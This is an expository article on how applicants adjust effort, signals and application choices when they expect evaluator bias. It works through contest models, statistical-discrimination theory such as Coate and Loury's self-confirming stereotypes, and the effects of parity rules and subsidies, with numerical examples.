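# How candidates respond to expected evaluator bias in admissions and hiring: effort, signals and incentives

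## Evaluator bias and the candidate's choice of effort

When colleges and employers have more candidates than places, they choose by scoring merit with an exam, an essay, an interview or a reading of the CV. Much research on bias in this kind of selection examines whether evaluators score one group below equally good members of another, and which rules would correct for it. But candidates also react to the evaluation they expect. A student who expects a lower mark may study less because the place seems out of reach, or study more to make up the difference. Either response changes the merit that evaluators score. Economists study these reactions with experiments, admissions records and game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose.

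Lena, a hypothetical applicant with one year of school left, wants to attend a college that has places for a tenth of its applicants. This share is the *selection rate*, c, here 0.1. Readers score every application, and the college fills its places with the highest scorers. The lowest score it accepts is the *cutoff*. Lena has heard that the readers mark down applicants from her region. She must decide how much *effort* to make in her remaining year, meaning anything that takes time, money or energy and raises her merit or her score, such as study, tutoring or practice essays.

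### What the applicant expects

*Evaluator bias*, written β, is the factor by which readers multiply a group's true merit when they score it. It lies between 0 and 1, where 1 means no bias. If β is 0.8, an application that deserves 90 points gets 72. Lena cannot observe β, so her effort depends on *perceived bias*, the β she believes she faces. A whole region may therefore prepare for a penalty that does not exist or be unprepared for a real one.

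Beliefs about discrimination in hiring do not always match employers' behavior. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to jobs at 108 large companies and found that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points relative to a distinctively white one. This gap measures employers' behavior, though it is not an estimate of β. Evidence on applicants' beliefs comes from the online survey in *Public perceptions of discrimination at large firms*, which compared respondents' views of particular firms with the results of a large résumé experiment. Beliefs about gender discrimination tracked the measured gaps closely, while beliefs about racial discrimination tracked them only weakly. Respondents also thought that selective firms discriminate more often, whereas the experiment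 found much of the discrimination at less selective ones.

People can also misjudge a supposed disadvantage in college admissions by a wide margin. In *Affirmative Action and Its Mythology*, Fryer and Loury (2005) calculated from a 2000 survey that 40 percent of white American adults thought it likely that they or someone they knew had lost a college place to an unqualified Black applicant. They then assumed that elite colleges accept 20 percent of applicants, that 15 percent of entrants are Black or Hispanic, and, absurdly, that all of those entrants owe their places to racial preference. Even then, those places would equal only 3 percent of the number of applicants, while the colleges reject 80 percent.

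Lena may also expect to gain less from the place itself, even if the readers score her fairly. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models this with *perceived value*, written ρ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives one group's expected gain from selection as a fraction of the other's. In the model, the institution observes merit perfectly and applies one standard to everybody, but the groups still make different efforts. The paper cites pay gaps as one reason to expect ρ below 1, since American women earned 83.1 percent of what men earned in 2021. It also allows for the reverse, because in credit, housing or education a disadvantaged group may have more to gain if its alternatives are worse.

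### The return to a little more effort

Lena pays for her effort whether or not she gets in, and the number of places is fixed. Economists call such a game a *contest*. Her payoff is

v × P(e) − k(e),

where v is what the place is worth to her, P(e) is her probability of selection if she makes effort e, and k(e) is what the effort costs. The other applicants face the same kind of choice, and the cutoff depends on what they all do. In a *Nash equilibrium* no candidate could gain by changing her own effort while everyone else's stays as it is. One applicant among thousands hardly moves the cutoff, so it can stay fixed for now, although it would shift if Lena's whole region changed its habits together.

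Suppose Lena's score equals her effort, minus a penalty b for evaluator bias, plus random noise that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The noise represents chance factors such as a good or bad day, a generous reader or a lucky question. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2021) uses a score of this form, with a fixed quality instead of effort. It subtracts the bias rather than multiplying by it because this makes more sense for normally distributed quality.

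A little more effort helps Lena only if it lifts her score over the cutoff, so its value depends on how likely her score is to land right at the cutoff. With cutoff t, that likelihood is the height of the normal curve at e − b − t. She keeps adding effort as long as v times this height exceeds the cost of the next bit of effort. The table gives the height before and after she expects a penalty of 1.

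| Expected score minus cutoff, no penalty | Height, no penalty | Height, penalty of 1 | Pull on effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.242 | 0.054 | down |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.242 | down |
| 0.5 | 0.352 | 0.352 | none |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.399 | up |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.242 | up |

A candidate at the cutoff loses about two fifths of the return to extra work, so she works less. This is *discouragement*, a fall in effort because expected bias lowers the return to it. For a candidate one unit above the cutoff, the penalty removes her margin, so each additional point matters more and she works harder. This is *compensating effort*. A penalty of b raises the effort of candidates whose expected score would otherwise clear the cutoff by more than b/2 and lowers the effort of everyone else. A large enough penalty therefore discourages any candidate, however strong.

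How much expected bias changes effort depends on costs. Suppose effort e costs e²/2, the form that *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau, 2022) assumes up to a constant, and the cutoff is 2. A candidate who values the place at 5 chooses an effort of about 2 when she expects no bias, which gives her an even chance of selection. If she expects a penalty of 1, her best effort is about 0.02. As she cuts effort, its marginal return falls faster than its marginal cost, so she keeps cutting until she makes almost no effort. With an easier cutoff of 0.5 and a place worth 1.25, the same penalty only lowers effort from 0.5 to 0.22.

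With the cutoff again at 2, a candidate who values the place at 12.4 chooses an effort of 3 without bias and about 3.75 with it. The extra effort makes up for only three quarters of the penalty, so her chance of getting the place still falls from 84 to 77 percent, while the cost of her effort rises from 4.5 to 7. An outsider who saw only her record would think her a stronger applicant than if there were no bias.

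The table does not show that bias can also lead some of these candidates to drop out. Bias raises the return to their next hour of effort but lowers their overall payoff from competing. With a cutoff of 5 and a place worth 24.8, a candidate who expected no bias would choose an effort of 6. Under a penalty of 1, she would have to raise her effort to about 6.9. The burden of that effort, 23.5, would exceed her expected gain of 19.9, so she drops out.

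The argument also depends on the candidate knowing roughly where she stands. If luck in the scoring and doubt about her own ability had a combined standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the same penalty would reduce the return to effort at the cutoff by only about 5 percent.

Multiplicative bias discourages effort more than subtractive bias, because it reduces what each unit of effort adds to the score as well as the score itself. With a cutoff of 2 and a β of 0.8, the bias moves a candidate at effort 2.5 exactly onto the cutoff, where the curve is highest, but her return to effort still falls from 0.352 to 0.319 (0.8 times 0.399). At effort 3, the return rises from 0.242 to 0.295. Fewer candidates therefore have reason to compensate by working harder than under subtractive bias. If the cutoff stays fixed, a lower perceived value ρ gives no candidate a reason to work harder, because it reduces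 v and therefore the return to effort at every point on the curve. So when a group works harder than its rivals, a low perceived value of the prize is an unlikely explanation, but expected bias is a possible one.

Stronger rivals have much the same two-sided effect on effort as a penalty. Cotton, Hickman and Price (2020), in *Affirmative Action, Shifting Competition, and Human Capital Accumulation*, modeled a large contest in which candidates differ in how hard they find it to acquire skills. When competition gets tougher, those who find it easiest invest more and the rest invest less. For every candidate short of the extremes, some increase in competition would lead her to invest less. The result concerns rivals, not evaluators, but a candidate who must beat better scores faces a problem similar to that of a candidate whose own scores are marked down.

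Fryer and Loury observed that a policy favoring a group may make effort less necessary for its members, or may make effort worthwhile by bringing places that had seemed unattainable within reach. They concluded that confident claims in advance about such a policy's effect on incentives are unfounded. The same holds for expected bias. Theory predicts whether a candidate should respond with more or less effort, given their distance from the cutoff, but a group's average response depends on how many of its members are on each side of the cutoff, which has to be determined from data.

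### Responses other than effort

Lena could also change what the readers see. A *signal* is anything evaluators can observe and use to infer merit or identity, such as a degree, a grade or a name. She might earn more certificates, or leave out anything that reveals her region.

Credentials make most sense as a response to *statistical discrimination*, which means judging individuals partly by beliefs about their group because individual information is imperfect. In the economist Edmund Phelps's classic account, an employer has no ill will and makes no systematic error but can measure one group's productivity less precisely. Suppose both groups average 50 and one worker from each scores 80 on a test. If the employer trusts the second group's scores less, and so gives the test a weight of 0.8 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, it will expect 74 from the first worker and 65 from the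 second. A hard, easily read credential narrows the gap because the employer relies less on the group average. Dickerson, Ratcliffe and Rohenkohl (2022), in *Anticipated labour market discrimination and educational achievement*, cite theories in which students who anticipate discrimination invest more in education for this reason, and examine the idea using survey data on young people in England. In other models, the employer's low opinion is a *self-confirming belief*, which leads members of the group to act in a way that makes it true.

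Expected bias may also affect where candidates apply. In *Public perceptions of discrimination at large firms*, one-third of respondents said they had put off applying for a job because they feared discrimination. Researchers who tracked job seekers reported in Time that African Americans searched more broadly than whites, and that past experience of discrimination seemed to be part of the reason. A candidate can avoid one employer and still apply to many others. Where several institutions compete for the same people, economists often look for a *stable matching*, an assignment in which no candidate and institution would both prefer each other to the matches they got.

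These choices distort the usual measures of fairness. The *representation ratio* is the selection rate of the less selected group divided by that of the more selected group. *Demographic parity* requires an institution to select every group at the same rate, which gives a ratio of 1. In India's 2024 JEE Advanced engineering entrance exam, 40,284 of 139,180 male candidates (28.9 percent) and 7,964 of 41,020 female candidates (19.4 percent) qualified, according to figures that Celis and colleagues collected, so the ratio was 0.67. Suppose a firm hires 20 of 100 applicants from one group and 10 of 100 from another, a ratio of 0.5. If 50 of the second group's unsuccessful applicants had expected rejection and not applied, the firm would have hired 10 of 50, and the ratio would have been 1 even though it hired the same people.

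### Models that hold merit fixed

Some mathematical models of bias in selection leave out candidates' choice of effort. *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models a committee whose unconscious attitudes lower its estimates of minority candidates. Each candidate has a fixed potential, drawn from the same distribution for both groups. The committee estimates majority candidates' potential correctly but divides minority candidates' potential by a constant above 1, which is the inverse of β as defined above. It then picks the few candidates with the highest estimates for interview.

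The Rooney Rule, which the National Football League adopted in 2002, originally required a team looking for a head coach to interview at least one minority candidate. In the simplest case, there are two interview places and the committee is so biased that it ranks every majority candidate first. The rule then replaces the second-best majority candidate with the best minority candidate. Potentials follow a power law, in which a few people are far better than the rest. Under one such law, the second-best majority candidate has on average half the potential of the best, while the best minority candidate has √α times that potential, where α is the number of minority applicants per majority applicant. The rule therefore improves the shortlist whenever α exceeds one quarter. With milder bias, it helps only if the bias passes a threshold that depends on α and on the power law. *The Effect of the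 Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* (2020) extends this analysis to repeated selections, in which the panel's bias can change as it sees how good the minority candidates are. It also covers rules that reserve more than one interview. The league raised its own minimum to two minority candidates in 2020.

Candidates make no decisions in Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2018 model, which suits their question of whether a rule improves selection from a given pool. The extensions they proposed, such as noisy scores and more than one reserved interview, also keep the pool fixed. Emelianov and colleagues objected in 2022 that real candidates adapt to the selection procedure, and that models with fixed quality cannot show how this affects discrimination or the rules against it.

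The omission matters most when inferring bias from past decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan derived a formula for estimating bias from a hiring history. Suppose a firm hires one person a year from equally large pools, and two of its ten hires over ten years come from the minority group. Under the same power law, the most likely explanation is that the committee divides minority potential by √(10/2 − 1) = 2, a β of 0.5. But the formula assumes that both groups have the same spread of potential. If minority candidates had expected bias and prepared so much less that each one's potential was half what it would have been, an unbiased committee would be expected to produce the same record. If they had worked harder to compensate, the formula would underestimate a biased committee's bias.

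## Models in which low expectations confirm themselves

Employers' low expectations can leave one group less qualified than another, even if the two groups start out equally able and evaluators are unbiased (a β of 1). Employers who expect little of a group give few of its members good jobs, so fewer of them choose to acquire the skills. Each employer who checks then finds the low opinion confirmed.

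### Arrow's argument

The idea comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow. *The Theory of Discrimination* (1971, published in a book in 1973) traced discrimination to employers' beliefs about a group, whereas the main earlier theory had traced it to their distaste for the group.

In the version that Fang and Moro (2010) give in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, employers can see a worker's race at no cost, but must pay for a test to learn whether the worker can do a skilled job. They pay the skilled wage only to workers who turn out to be skilled. The fewer skilled workers a group contains, the more tests an employer has to buy to find one, and competition between employers passes that cost on to the group's wage:

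skilled wage = value of a skilled worker − (cost of a test ÷ share of the group that is skilled).

Suppose a skilled worker is worth 10 to a firm, a test costs 2 and unskilled work pays 1. If half of a group is skilled, its skilled wage is 6. If a quarter is skilled, the wage is 2. Acquiring the skill therefore raises pay by 5 in one case and by 1 in the other. Now suppose that in every group half the people can acquire the skill at a cost of 5 or less, and a quarter at a cost of 1 or less. Then the belief that half of a group is skilled leads half of it to train, and the belief that a quarter is skilled leads a quarter to train. Both are self-confirming beliefs, and employers can hold one about whites and the other about Blacks. (The example keeps a skilled worker's value fixed, while in Arrow's model it varies with the number of skilled workers.)

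Fang and Moro point out a gap in the argument. A worker who takes the skilled job and fails the test earns nothing, while the unskilled job pays a positive wage. So no unskilled worker should want the skilled job, and employers would have little reason to test.

### A noisy test and a hiring standard

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, built a complete model on Arrow's idea. They assumed equal pay for equal work and let employers decide who gets the better job. Paying two groups differently for the same job is flagrantly illegal and fairly easy to detect, whereas discrimination in job assignment is harder to see.

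Each worker first decides whether to invest in becoming qualified, for instance by working hard at school. The cost of investing, k, varies from person to person, but G(k), the share of a group whose cost is k or less, is the same for both groups. An employer then sees the worker's group and test score, but not whether the worker invested. Qualified workers tend to score higher, though the two ranges of scores overlap. The employer assigns the worker to either the better job or the ordinary one. The better job is worth v to any worker, qualified or not. The employer gains g from a qualified worker in the better job, loses l from an unqualified one, and breaks even on anyone in the ordinary job.

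Let π be the share of a group that employers believe to be qualified. For a worker with a given score, the odds of being qualified are

π/(1 − π) × (frequency of that score among the qualified ÷ its frequency among the unqualified).

The employer offers the better job if these odds are at least l/g. Since high scores are relatively more common among qualified workers, the employer in effect sets a minimum score, the standard s(π). The standard falls as π rises, so employers demand higher scores from a group they believe has a smaller share of qualified workers.

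Workers decide whether to invest by looking at the standard they expect to face. Let Q(s) be the chance that a qualified worker meets the standard s, and U(s) the chance that an unqualified worker does. A worker invests if

k ≤ v × [Q(s) − U(s)].

If the standard is so high that nobody meets it, or so low that everybody does, the difference in brackets is zero and candidates gain nothing by investing. The difference is largest somewhere in between. The return to Lena's effort also peaked in the middle, because effort mattered most when her score was near the cutoff.

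In equilibrium, the share that employers believe to be qualified must equal the share that invests when employers act on that belief:

π = G(v × [Q(s(π)) − U(s(π))]).

This equation can have several solutions because its right-hand side rises and then falls as π goes from 0 to 1. Zero is a solution whenever becoming qualified costs everybody something, because employers who think nobody is qualified hire nobody for the better job, so nobody invests. As π increases, the standard comes within reach, and the share of workers who invest may rise faster than π and overtake it. Later the standard becomes so easy that the share falls below π again. Each value of π at which the two are equal is a self-confirming belief. Coate and Loury proved that, if the scores and costs vary smoothly, there are at least two solutions above zero when some standard would lead a larger share of workers to invest than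 the share employers must believe qualified to choose that standard. This condition holds if the job is valuable enough to workers, or if the employer's gain is large enough relative to the loss.

Discrimination arises when the two groups settle on different solutions. No single employer can end it, even one who understands the mechanism. Workers invest before they know which employer they will meet, so better treatment at one firm hardly changes their incentives.

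### The model in numbers

Suppose the better job is worth 1 to a worker and workers' investment costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a return of 0.4, for example, leads 40 percent of a group to invest. Qualified workers pass the test 40 percent of the time and get an unclear result 60 percent of the time. Unqualified workers fail 80 percent of the time and get an unclear result 20 percent of the time. The employer gains 1 from a qualified hire and loses 4 from an unqualified one.

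Employers always want workers who pass and, without outside intervention, never want workers who fail, so they only have to decide whether to hire workers with unclear results. If they do, an investor is certain to get the job and a non-investor gets it with a probability of 0.2, so investing is worth 0.8 and 80 percent of the group invests. If they don't, an investor gets the job with a probability of 0.4 and a non-investor never does, so 40 percent invest.

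Each policy is the employers' best response to the behavior it causes. When 80 percent of a group is qualified, 48 percent of its members are qualified and get an unclear result, while 4 percent are unqualified and get one. The odds that a candidate with an unclear result is qualified are therefore 12 to 1, above the 4 to 1 the employer needs, so the employer accepts. When 40 percent of the group is qualified, the figures are 24 and 12 percent, the odds are only 2 to 1, and the employer rejects candidates with unclear results. The tipping point is a belief that 4/7 of the group, about 57 percent, is qualified. The model also has an equilibrium there, with employers accepting three sevenths of candidates with unclear results, but a small error in their beliefs would move the group up to 80 percent qualified or down to 40.

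Members of the group stuck at 40 percent get the better job 16 percent of the time instead of 84 percent, and employers earn 0.16 per worker from the group instead of 0.64. If the group moved to the 80 percent equilibrium, every member would gain, whatever their cost of investing, and the majority would lose nothing.

### Requiring equal hiring rates

A regulator who could see every test result could require employers to treat equal results equally. Suppose the minority makes up 10 percent of workers, and 40 percent of minority workers invest, compared with 80 percent of majority workers. Employers who had to ignore group identity would face a pool in which 76 percent are qualified. That is above the tipping point, so they would accept unclear results from everyone, and minority investment would rise to 80 percent. But regulators seldom see everything an employer knows about a candidate.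 Coate and Loury give the example of an outsider trying to judge whether two tenure decisions applied the same standard. They therefore studied demographic parity in the better job, a rule that a regulator can check from outcomes alone.

The table shows how a group responds to more and more lenient treatment.

| Results that employers accept | Share of the group that invests | Hiring rate for the better job |
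|---|---|---|
| Pass | 40% | 16% |
| Pass, unclear | 80% | 84% |
| Pass, unclear, a quarter of fails | 60% | 76% |
| Pass, unclear, half of fails | 40% | 76% |
| Pass, unclear, three quarters of fails | 20% | 84% |
| All | 0% | 100% |

Employers hire 84 percent of majority candidates. They can hire minority candidates at the same rate by accepting unclear results, provided that 80 percent of minority candidates invest. They can also do so by accepting unclear results and three quarters of fails, in which case only 20 percent invest. Candidates who invest are then certain to get the job, and those who don't invest have a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8 of getting it, so investing raises the chance of being hired by only 0.2. Both outcomes satisfy the rule and confirm the employers' beliefs. Coate and Loury call the second outcome a patronizing equilibrium. Employers think minority candidates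 are less capable, make the job easier for them to get, and so remove much of their reason to become capable.

The starting point determines which of the two outcomes occurs. Suppose employers initially believe that 40 percent of minority workers are qualified. If they accepted everyone with a pass or an unclear result, they would hire only 52 percent of minority workers. To reach 84 percent, they must also accept two thirds of those who fail. Investing is then worth 0.27, and the share of minority workers who are qualified drops to 27 percent. When employers notice, they accept 73 percent of those who fail, and the share who invest falls to 22 percent, then to just over 20 percent.

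The good outcome is unstable under demographic parity. Suppose minority investment slipped from 80 percent to 79. Without the rule, employers would still accept unclear results, and the next cohort would invest at 80 percent again. With the rule, the minority's hiring rate would fall slightly below the majority's, employers would make up the difference by hiring a few minority candidates who failed the test, and investment would drop to 76 percent and eventually to 20. The rule would produce the good outcome only if employers and workers changed their expectations together.

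The size of the minority also matters. To narrow the gap in hiring rates, an employer can hire minority workers who failed, at a loss of 4 each, or turn away majority workers with unclear results, at a loss of 8/13 each. When the minority is small, closing a given gap takes few extra minority hires but many majority rejections. In the example, employers prefer the extra hires when the minority makes up less than 2/15 of workers, about 13 percent.

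The patronizing equilibrium has a representation ratio of 1, which is perfect parity, but 95 percent of the majority workers in the better job are qualified, compared with 24 percent of the minority workers. While the rule lasts, every minority worker does at least as well as a majority worker with the same cost of investing, because even a minority worker who does not invest gets the better job 80 percent of the time. The harm comes when the rule ends, since employers go back to rejecting unclear results and the minority returns to 40 percent investment and a hiring rate of 16 percent. Coate and Loury set out to learn whether the gains would outlast the rule, and in this equilibrium they do not.

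Their own example uses a different test, in which 70 percent of qualified workers pass and 30 percent get an unclear result. Unqualified workers again fail 80 percent of the time. The employer's gain from a qualified worker is two thirds of the loss from an unqualified one. If the job is worth 0.7, the two self-confirming investment rates are 56 and 49 percent, and under demographic parity the rate for a small minority (below about 9 percent of workers) falls from 49 to 44 percent. The drop from 40 to 20 percent in the example above is much bigger because the two starting equilibria are further apart. In both examples the minority's rate ends up at 100 percent minus the majority's, so the policy worsens employers' opinion of the minority whenever the two initial rates add up to more than 100 percent.

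### When the rule works, and what might work better

Coate and Loury found that demographic parity must eliminate the stereotype if a stricter standard always lowers a group's hiring rate. Only one standard can then produce any given rate, so equal rates imply equal standards and equal investment. This condition does not hold in the table, where accepting some candidates who fail the test reduces the hiring rate from 84 to 76 percent as investment collapses. As a rule of thumb, it holds if the test carries little information about who invested, or if the average worker would not find investment worthwhile even under the best incentives. Coate and Loury did not conclude that parity rules usually fail. But even when such a rule eliminates the stereotype, it need not help anyone, because both groups could settle at 40 percent.

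A modest preference can widen a skill gap even where no stereotype exists, depending again on which side of the hump the group is on. Suppose minority workers find it harder to acquire skills, perhaps because of worse schools. If both groups face fairly easy standards, lowering the minority's standard a little and raising the majority's will bring more minority workers into good jobs, but it will also reduce their investment in skills and increase the majority's. If both groups face demanding standards, the same policy will bring more minority workers into good jobs and also narrow the skill gap.

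The laboratory evidence is more favorable to affirmative action than the theory is. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) easily reproduced the good outcome but not the patronizing one, because their participants invested more than the model predicts.

Paying the workers directly avoids the problem. In the numerical example, a regulator could lift investment from 40 percent to the tipping point by promising every minority worker who gets the better job a bonus of 3/7 of the job's value. Employers would start to accept unclear results, which would make investing worthwhile for nearly everyone, and the regulator could then phase out the bonus while investment settled at 80 percent. A bonus to employers for each minority hire also works in this example if it lies between 2/3 and 4. Above 4, employers would hire everybody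 and nobody would invest. The employer bonus is less reliable when test scores are continuous. Coate and Loury showed that if the majority's standard is already so easy that easing it further would weaken incentives, no employer bonus can remove the stereotype. A worker bonus raises investment at any given standard.

Coate and Loury allowed one exception. If employers hire nobody from a group for the better job, a bonus to workers has no effect, because the workers see no chance of collecting it. A bonus to employers then either changes nothing or leads them to hire everyone. Coate and Loury thought only affirmative action could make progress in that case.

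The model leaves out some reasons for such policies. Jackson (2024), in *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots*, stresses that people learn about jobs through friends and family, who tend to belong to the same group. Subsidies don't change these networks, so gaps can return when the subsidies end. Jackson lists affirmative action, mentorships and internships among the policies that can address these social causes. The model also has no fixed number of places, so a minority hire displaces a majority worker only if the employer chooses to comply that way.

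### Tests that measure one group less well

The self-confirming models start from identical groups and can have several outcomes. *Private Discrimination and Social Intervention in Competitive Labor Markets* (Lundberg and Startz, 1983) combines investment with Phelps's assumption that employers measure one group's productivity less precisely. Its model has only one outcome, and the groups differ because the test is less precise for one of them.

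In Fang and Moro's account of it, a worker's productivity is a + bX, where a is innate ability and X is investment, which costs kX²/2. Employers see productivity plus random noise and pay each worker their best estimate. As in Phelps's account, that estimate gives the score a weight of

w = σ²/(σ² + noise variance),

where σ² is the variance of ability. An extra unit of investment raises productivity by b but raises pay by only w × b, so the worker chooses X = wb/k. The group with the noisier test invests less and earns less on average, even though its innate ability is the same. With the weights of 0.8 and 0.5 from the Phelps example, and with b and k equal to 1, the two groups invest 0.8 and 0.5.

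Every worker in the group receives only part of the return to investment, which discourages investment. Because there is no cutoff, none has a reason to compensate by working harder.

A ban on group-specific pay can raise efficiency in this model. Suppose the groups are equally large, one group's test has no noise and the other's has a noise variance of half σ². Employers then put a weight of 1 on the first group's scores and 2/3 on the second's. Output net of investment costs, apart from innate ability, is w − w²/2 per worker, which is 0.5 in the first group, 0.444 in the second and 0.472 on average. If the law requires a single pay schedule and employers fit one straight line to both groups' scores, the common weight is 0.8 and net output is 0.48 per worker in both groups. Total investment falls slightly, but net output rises because investment shifts from people at the efficient level,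 where the last unit adds almost nothing to net output, to people who were investing too little.

The gain from a common schedule depends on how noisy the tests are. Average net output always rises if both groups' noise variances are below half σ². With weights of 0.8 and 0.5, however, the noisier test lowers the common weight so much that average net output falls from 0.4275 to 0.426. The ban would also need to cover recruitment. A common schedule underpays high scorers from the well-measured group, so firms would want to recruit them and avoid equally high scorers from the other group.

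### Groups that compete for the same jobs

In Coate and Loury's model, the two groups do not affect each other, so the majority would lose nothing if the minority reached the better equilibrium. Moro and Norman (2004), in *A general equilibrium model of statistical discrimination*, objected that this makes it hard to explain policies that shut groups out of certain professions, as under apartheid in South Africa. If discrimination were only a failure to coordinate, such policies would have brought the dominant group no benefit.

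Their model keeps Coate and Loury's investment decision and noisy test, but firms compete for workers, so wages equal expected productivity. Production requires both a complex job, which only qualified workers can do, and a simple job, which anyone can do. The more workers a firm has in one job, the less another worker adds there.

Suppose output is 2√(CS), where C is the number of qualified workers in the complex job and S is the number of workers in the simple job. When the simple job has four workers for every one in the complex job, an extra worker adds 2 in the complex job and 0.5 in the simple job. When the ratio is two to one, an extra worker adds 1.41 and 0.71, so the premium for complex work falls from 1.5 to 0.7. So when more of the majority becomes qualified, the reward for qualifying falls for the minority too. Each group's investment discourages the other's, which pushes the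 groups to specialize.

A discriminatory equilibrium can then exist even if an economy with a single group would have just one equilibrium. In an example from Fang and Moro, 5 percent of each group becomes qualified whatever the reward, because investing costs them nothing, and the highest test score is four times as common among qualified workers as among unqualified ones. If only this 5 percent of the minority invests, a minority worker with the highest score has a 17 percent chance of being qualified. At the wage levels above, a firm would need a 25 percent chance to prefer that worker for the complex job. It therefore places the whole minority in the simple job, where pay does not depend on the score, so nobody else in the minority has a reason to invest. Firms cannot produce without complex work, so they must fill those jobs from the majority, whose members do have a reason to invest.

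Unlike in Coate and Loury's model, the minority cannot escape by changing its own behavior. If it invested like the majority, workers for the complex job would become more plentiful, their wage premium would fall, and the majority would no longer want to invest as much. The majority gains from the minority's position as cheap labor in the simple job, so equality may require a policy that makes the majority worse off, which the majority has a motive to resist.

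Moro and Norman acknowledged that if firms could pay each worker according to that worker's own contribution to output, the only equilibrium would be efficient and color-blind. Beliefs can confirm themselves only where a score obtained before the job affects pay or placement. This condition fits admissions, or the first years of a career, better than jobs in which individual output is easy to count.

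### When employers are wrong

Employers in all these models hold accurate beliefs in equilibrium. If their beliefs are mistaken, the mistake does lasting damage only when it crosses the tipping point. In the numerical example with unclear results, suppose employers believe that 50 percent of a group is qualified when the true figure is 80. They reject unclear results, and investment falls to 40 percent, roughly in line with their mistaken belief. If they had believed 60 percent, they would have accepted unclear results, investment would have stayed at 80 percent, and experience would have corrected them.

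In *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination* (2026), Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues studied mistaken beliefs with workers' skills held fixed, as Phelps did. Suppose each worker produces either 1 or 0, half of a group produces 1, and employers think only 40 percent does. If employers know nothing about individuals, they pay everyone 0.4. If they can see each worker's productivity, average pay rises to 0.5. If they had overrated the group, the same information would lower its average pay. Escudé and colleagues split the effect of better information into two parts. It matches workers to tasks better, which never reduces a group's average pay, and it weakens the influence of employers' prior belief, which helps underrated groups and hurts overrated ones.

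Escudé and colleagues found that better tests are guaranteed to shrink the pay gap between equally skilled groups only under stringent conditions. For example, employers might believe that 70 percent of one group and 50 percent of another are qualified, when the two are equally skilled. Without a test, neither group gets the better job, because employers need to be 80 percent sure that a worker is qualified. With the three-result test, employers accept unclear results from the first group but reject them from the second. This partial information creates a gap that a perfect test would close.

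Echenique and Li (2025), in *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, predict that the underrated group works harder and the stereotype persists, almost the opposite of Coate and Loury's prediction. In Echenique and Li's model, performance depends on innate ability, effort and luck. Society has a fixed, wrong belief about a group's ability but learns how productive the group's effort is. An evaluator, such as a school or a manager, decides how closely to assess people. Closer assessment makes performance a better guide to ability, which increases the reward for extra effort.

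When members of an underrated group perform better than expected, society cannot attribute this to ability, so it concludes that their effort must be unusually productive. The evaluator then assesses them more closely to draw out more of this supposedly productive effort, and they respond by working harder. Their results keep exceeding what people with the ability society assumes they have should achieve, but society attributes the difference to productive effort and so never questions its belief about their ability.

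In a simple version of the model, effort adds its amount times its productivity to performance, an effort of e costs e²/2, and the market pays for half of any extra performance. A worker whose effort has a true productivity of 1 chooses an effort of 0.5, which adds 0.5 to performance. If society underrates the worker's ability by 0.22, it must attribute 0.72 to effort. That implies a productivity of 1.2 and an effort of 0.6, so society overestimates how hard the worker tries by a fifth. If closer assessment made the market pay for all of the extra performance, the estimate of productivity would fall to 1.1. Echenique and Li likewise find that closer assessment reduces the distortion, although it also makes the group work harder.

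If the market pays only for ability, the underrated group works harder but earns less. If it also pays for effort, the pay gap can narrow or reverse while the belief about ability stays just as wrong, so equal pay would not show that the stereotype has gone. For an overrated group, by contrast, disappointing results lead society to think the group's effort is unproductive, so the evaluator assesses it less and performance falls further. This can produce several equilibria, some with large errors even when the initial mistake about ability is small.

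The models make opposite predictions about effort because their evaluators act differently on a low opinion. In Coate and Loury's model, employers set and keep a higher standard, so an investment that leads to an unclear result earns nothing. In Echenique and Li's model, evaluators look more closely, so the reward reflects more of the extra effort. Whether low expectations discourage a group or make it work harder therefore depends partly on whether evaluators examine its members more carefully or simply reject more of them.

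## Contest models with a limited number of places

In Coate and Loury's model, an employer can give the better job to everyone who looks good enough, but a college with a hundred places can admit only a hundred applicants. If applicants from one region study less because they expect a penalty, the cutoff falls and applicants from elsewhere get in with less work. If they study more to compensate, the cutoff rises and some of their rivals give up. A single applicant can treat the cutoff as fixed, but in a contest model it depends on how all the applicants respond.

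### Effort, noise and cost

In the 2022 model of Emelianov and colleagues, a very large number of candidates compete for places, and a fixed share c of them are selected. Each chooses an effort e, which reduces her payoff by ke²/2. The value of k may differ between groups, for example because preparatory courses are a heavier burden for low-income families. A candidate's quality equals her effort plus luck. The selector sees effort through achievements such as courses taken, and has a noisy measure of quality, such as an interview. The noise is greater for one group, perhaps because interviewers are less familiar with its members.

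The selector is *Bayesian*, meaning that it combines the two pieces of evidence in the statistically best way and knows how noisy each group's interviews are:

estimated quality = w × interview result + (1 − w) × effort,

where w is the variance of luck divided by the variance of luck plus noise, the same kind of weight as in Phelps's account. Suppose the variance of luck is 1. If interviews measure one group perfectly, w is 1, and the estimates for people who made the same effort have a standard deviation of 1. If the noise variance for the other group is 3, w is 1/4. The selector then goes mostly by effort, and the standard deviation of its estimates is only 0.5. So a noisier interview makes the outcome more predictable for a candidate who has done the work.

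Candidates affect one another only through the cutoff. Each group's best effort depends on the cutoff, and the cutoff depends on those efforts because it must fill exactly the available places. Emelianov and colleagues proved that only one cutoff satisfies both conditions. A gap between groups must therefore come from a difference in the cost of effort or in noise, whereas in Coate and Loury's model a gap can also arise between identical groups because employers hold different beliefs about them.

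### When the place is worth a lot

Most of the paper's results concern high stakes, such as admission to a top college. As the cutoff rises, a candidate's best effort at first rises too, because she wants to stay safely above it. Once the cost of clearing the cutoff is about as large as the value of the place, her best effort drops almost to zero. For a place worth v, this dropout point is roughly √(2v/k), the effort e at which the cost ke²/2 equals v.

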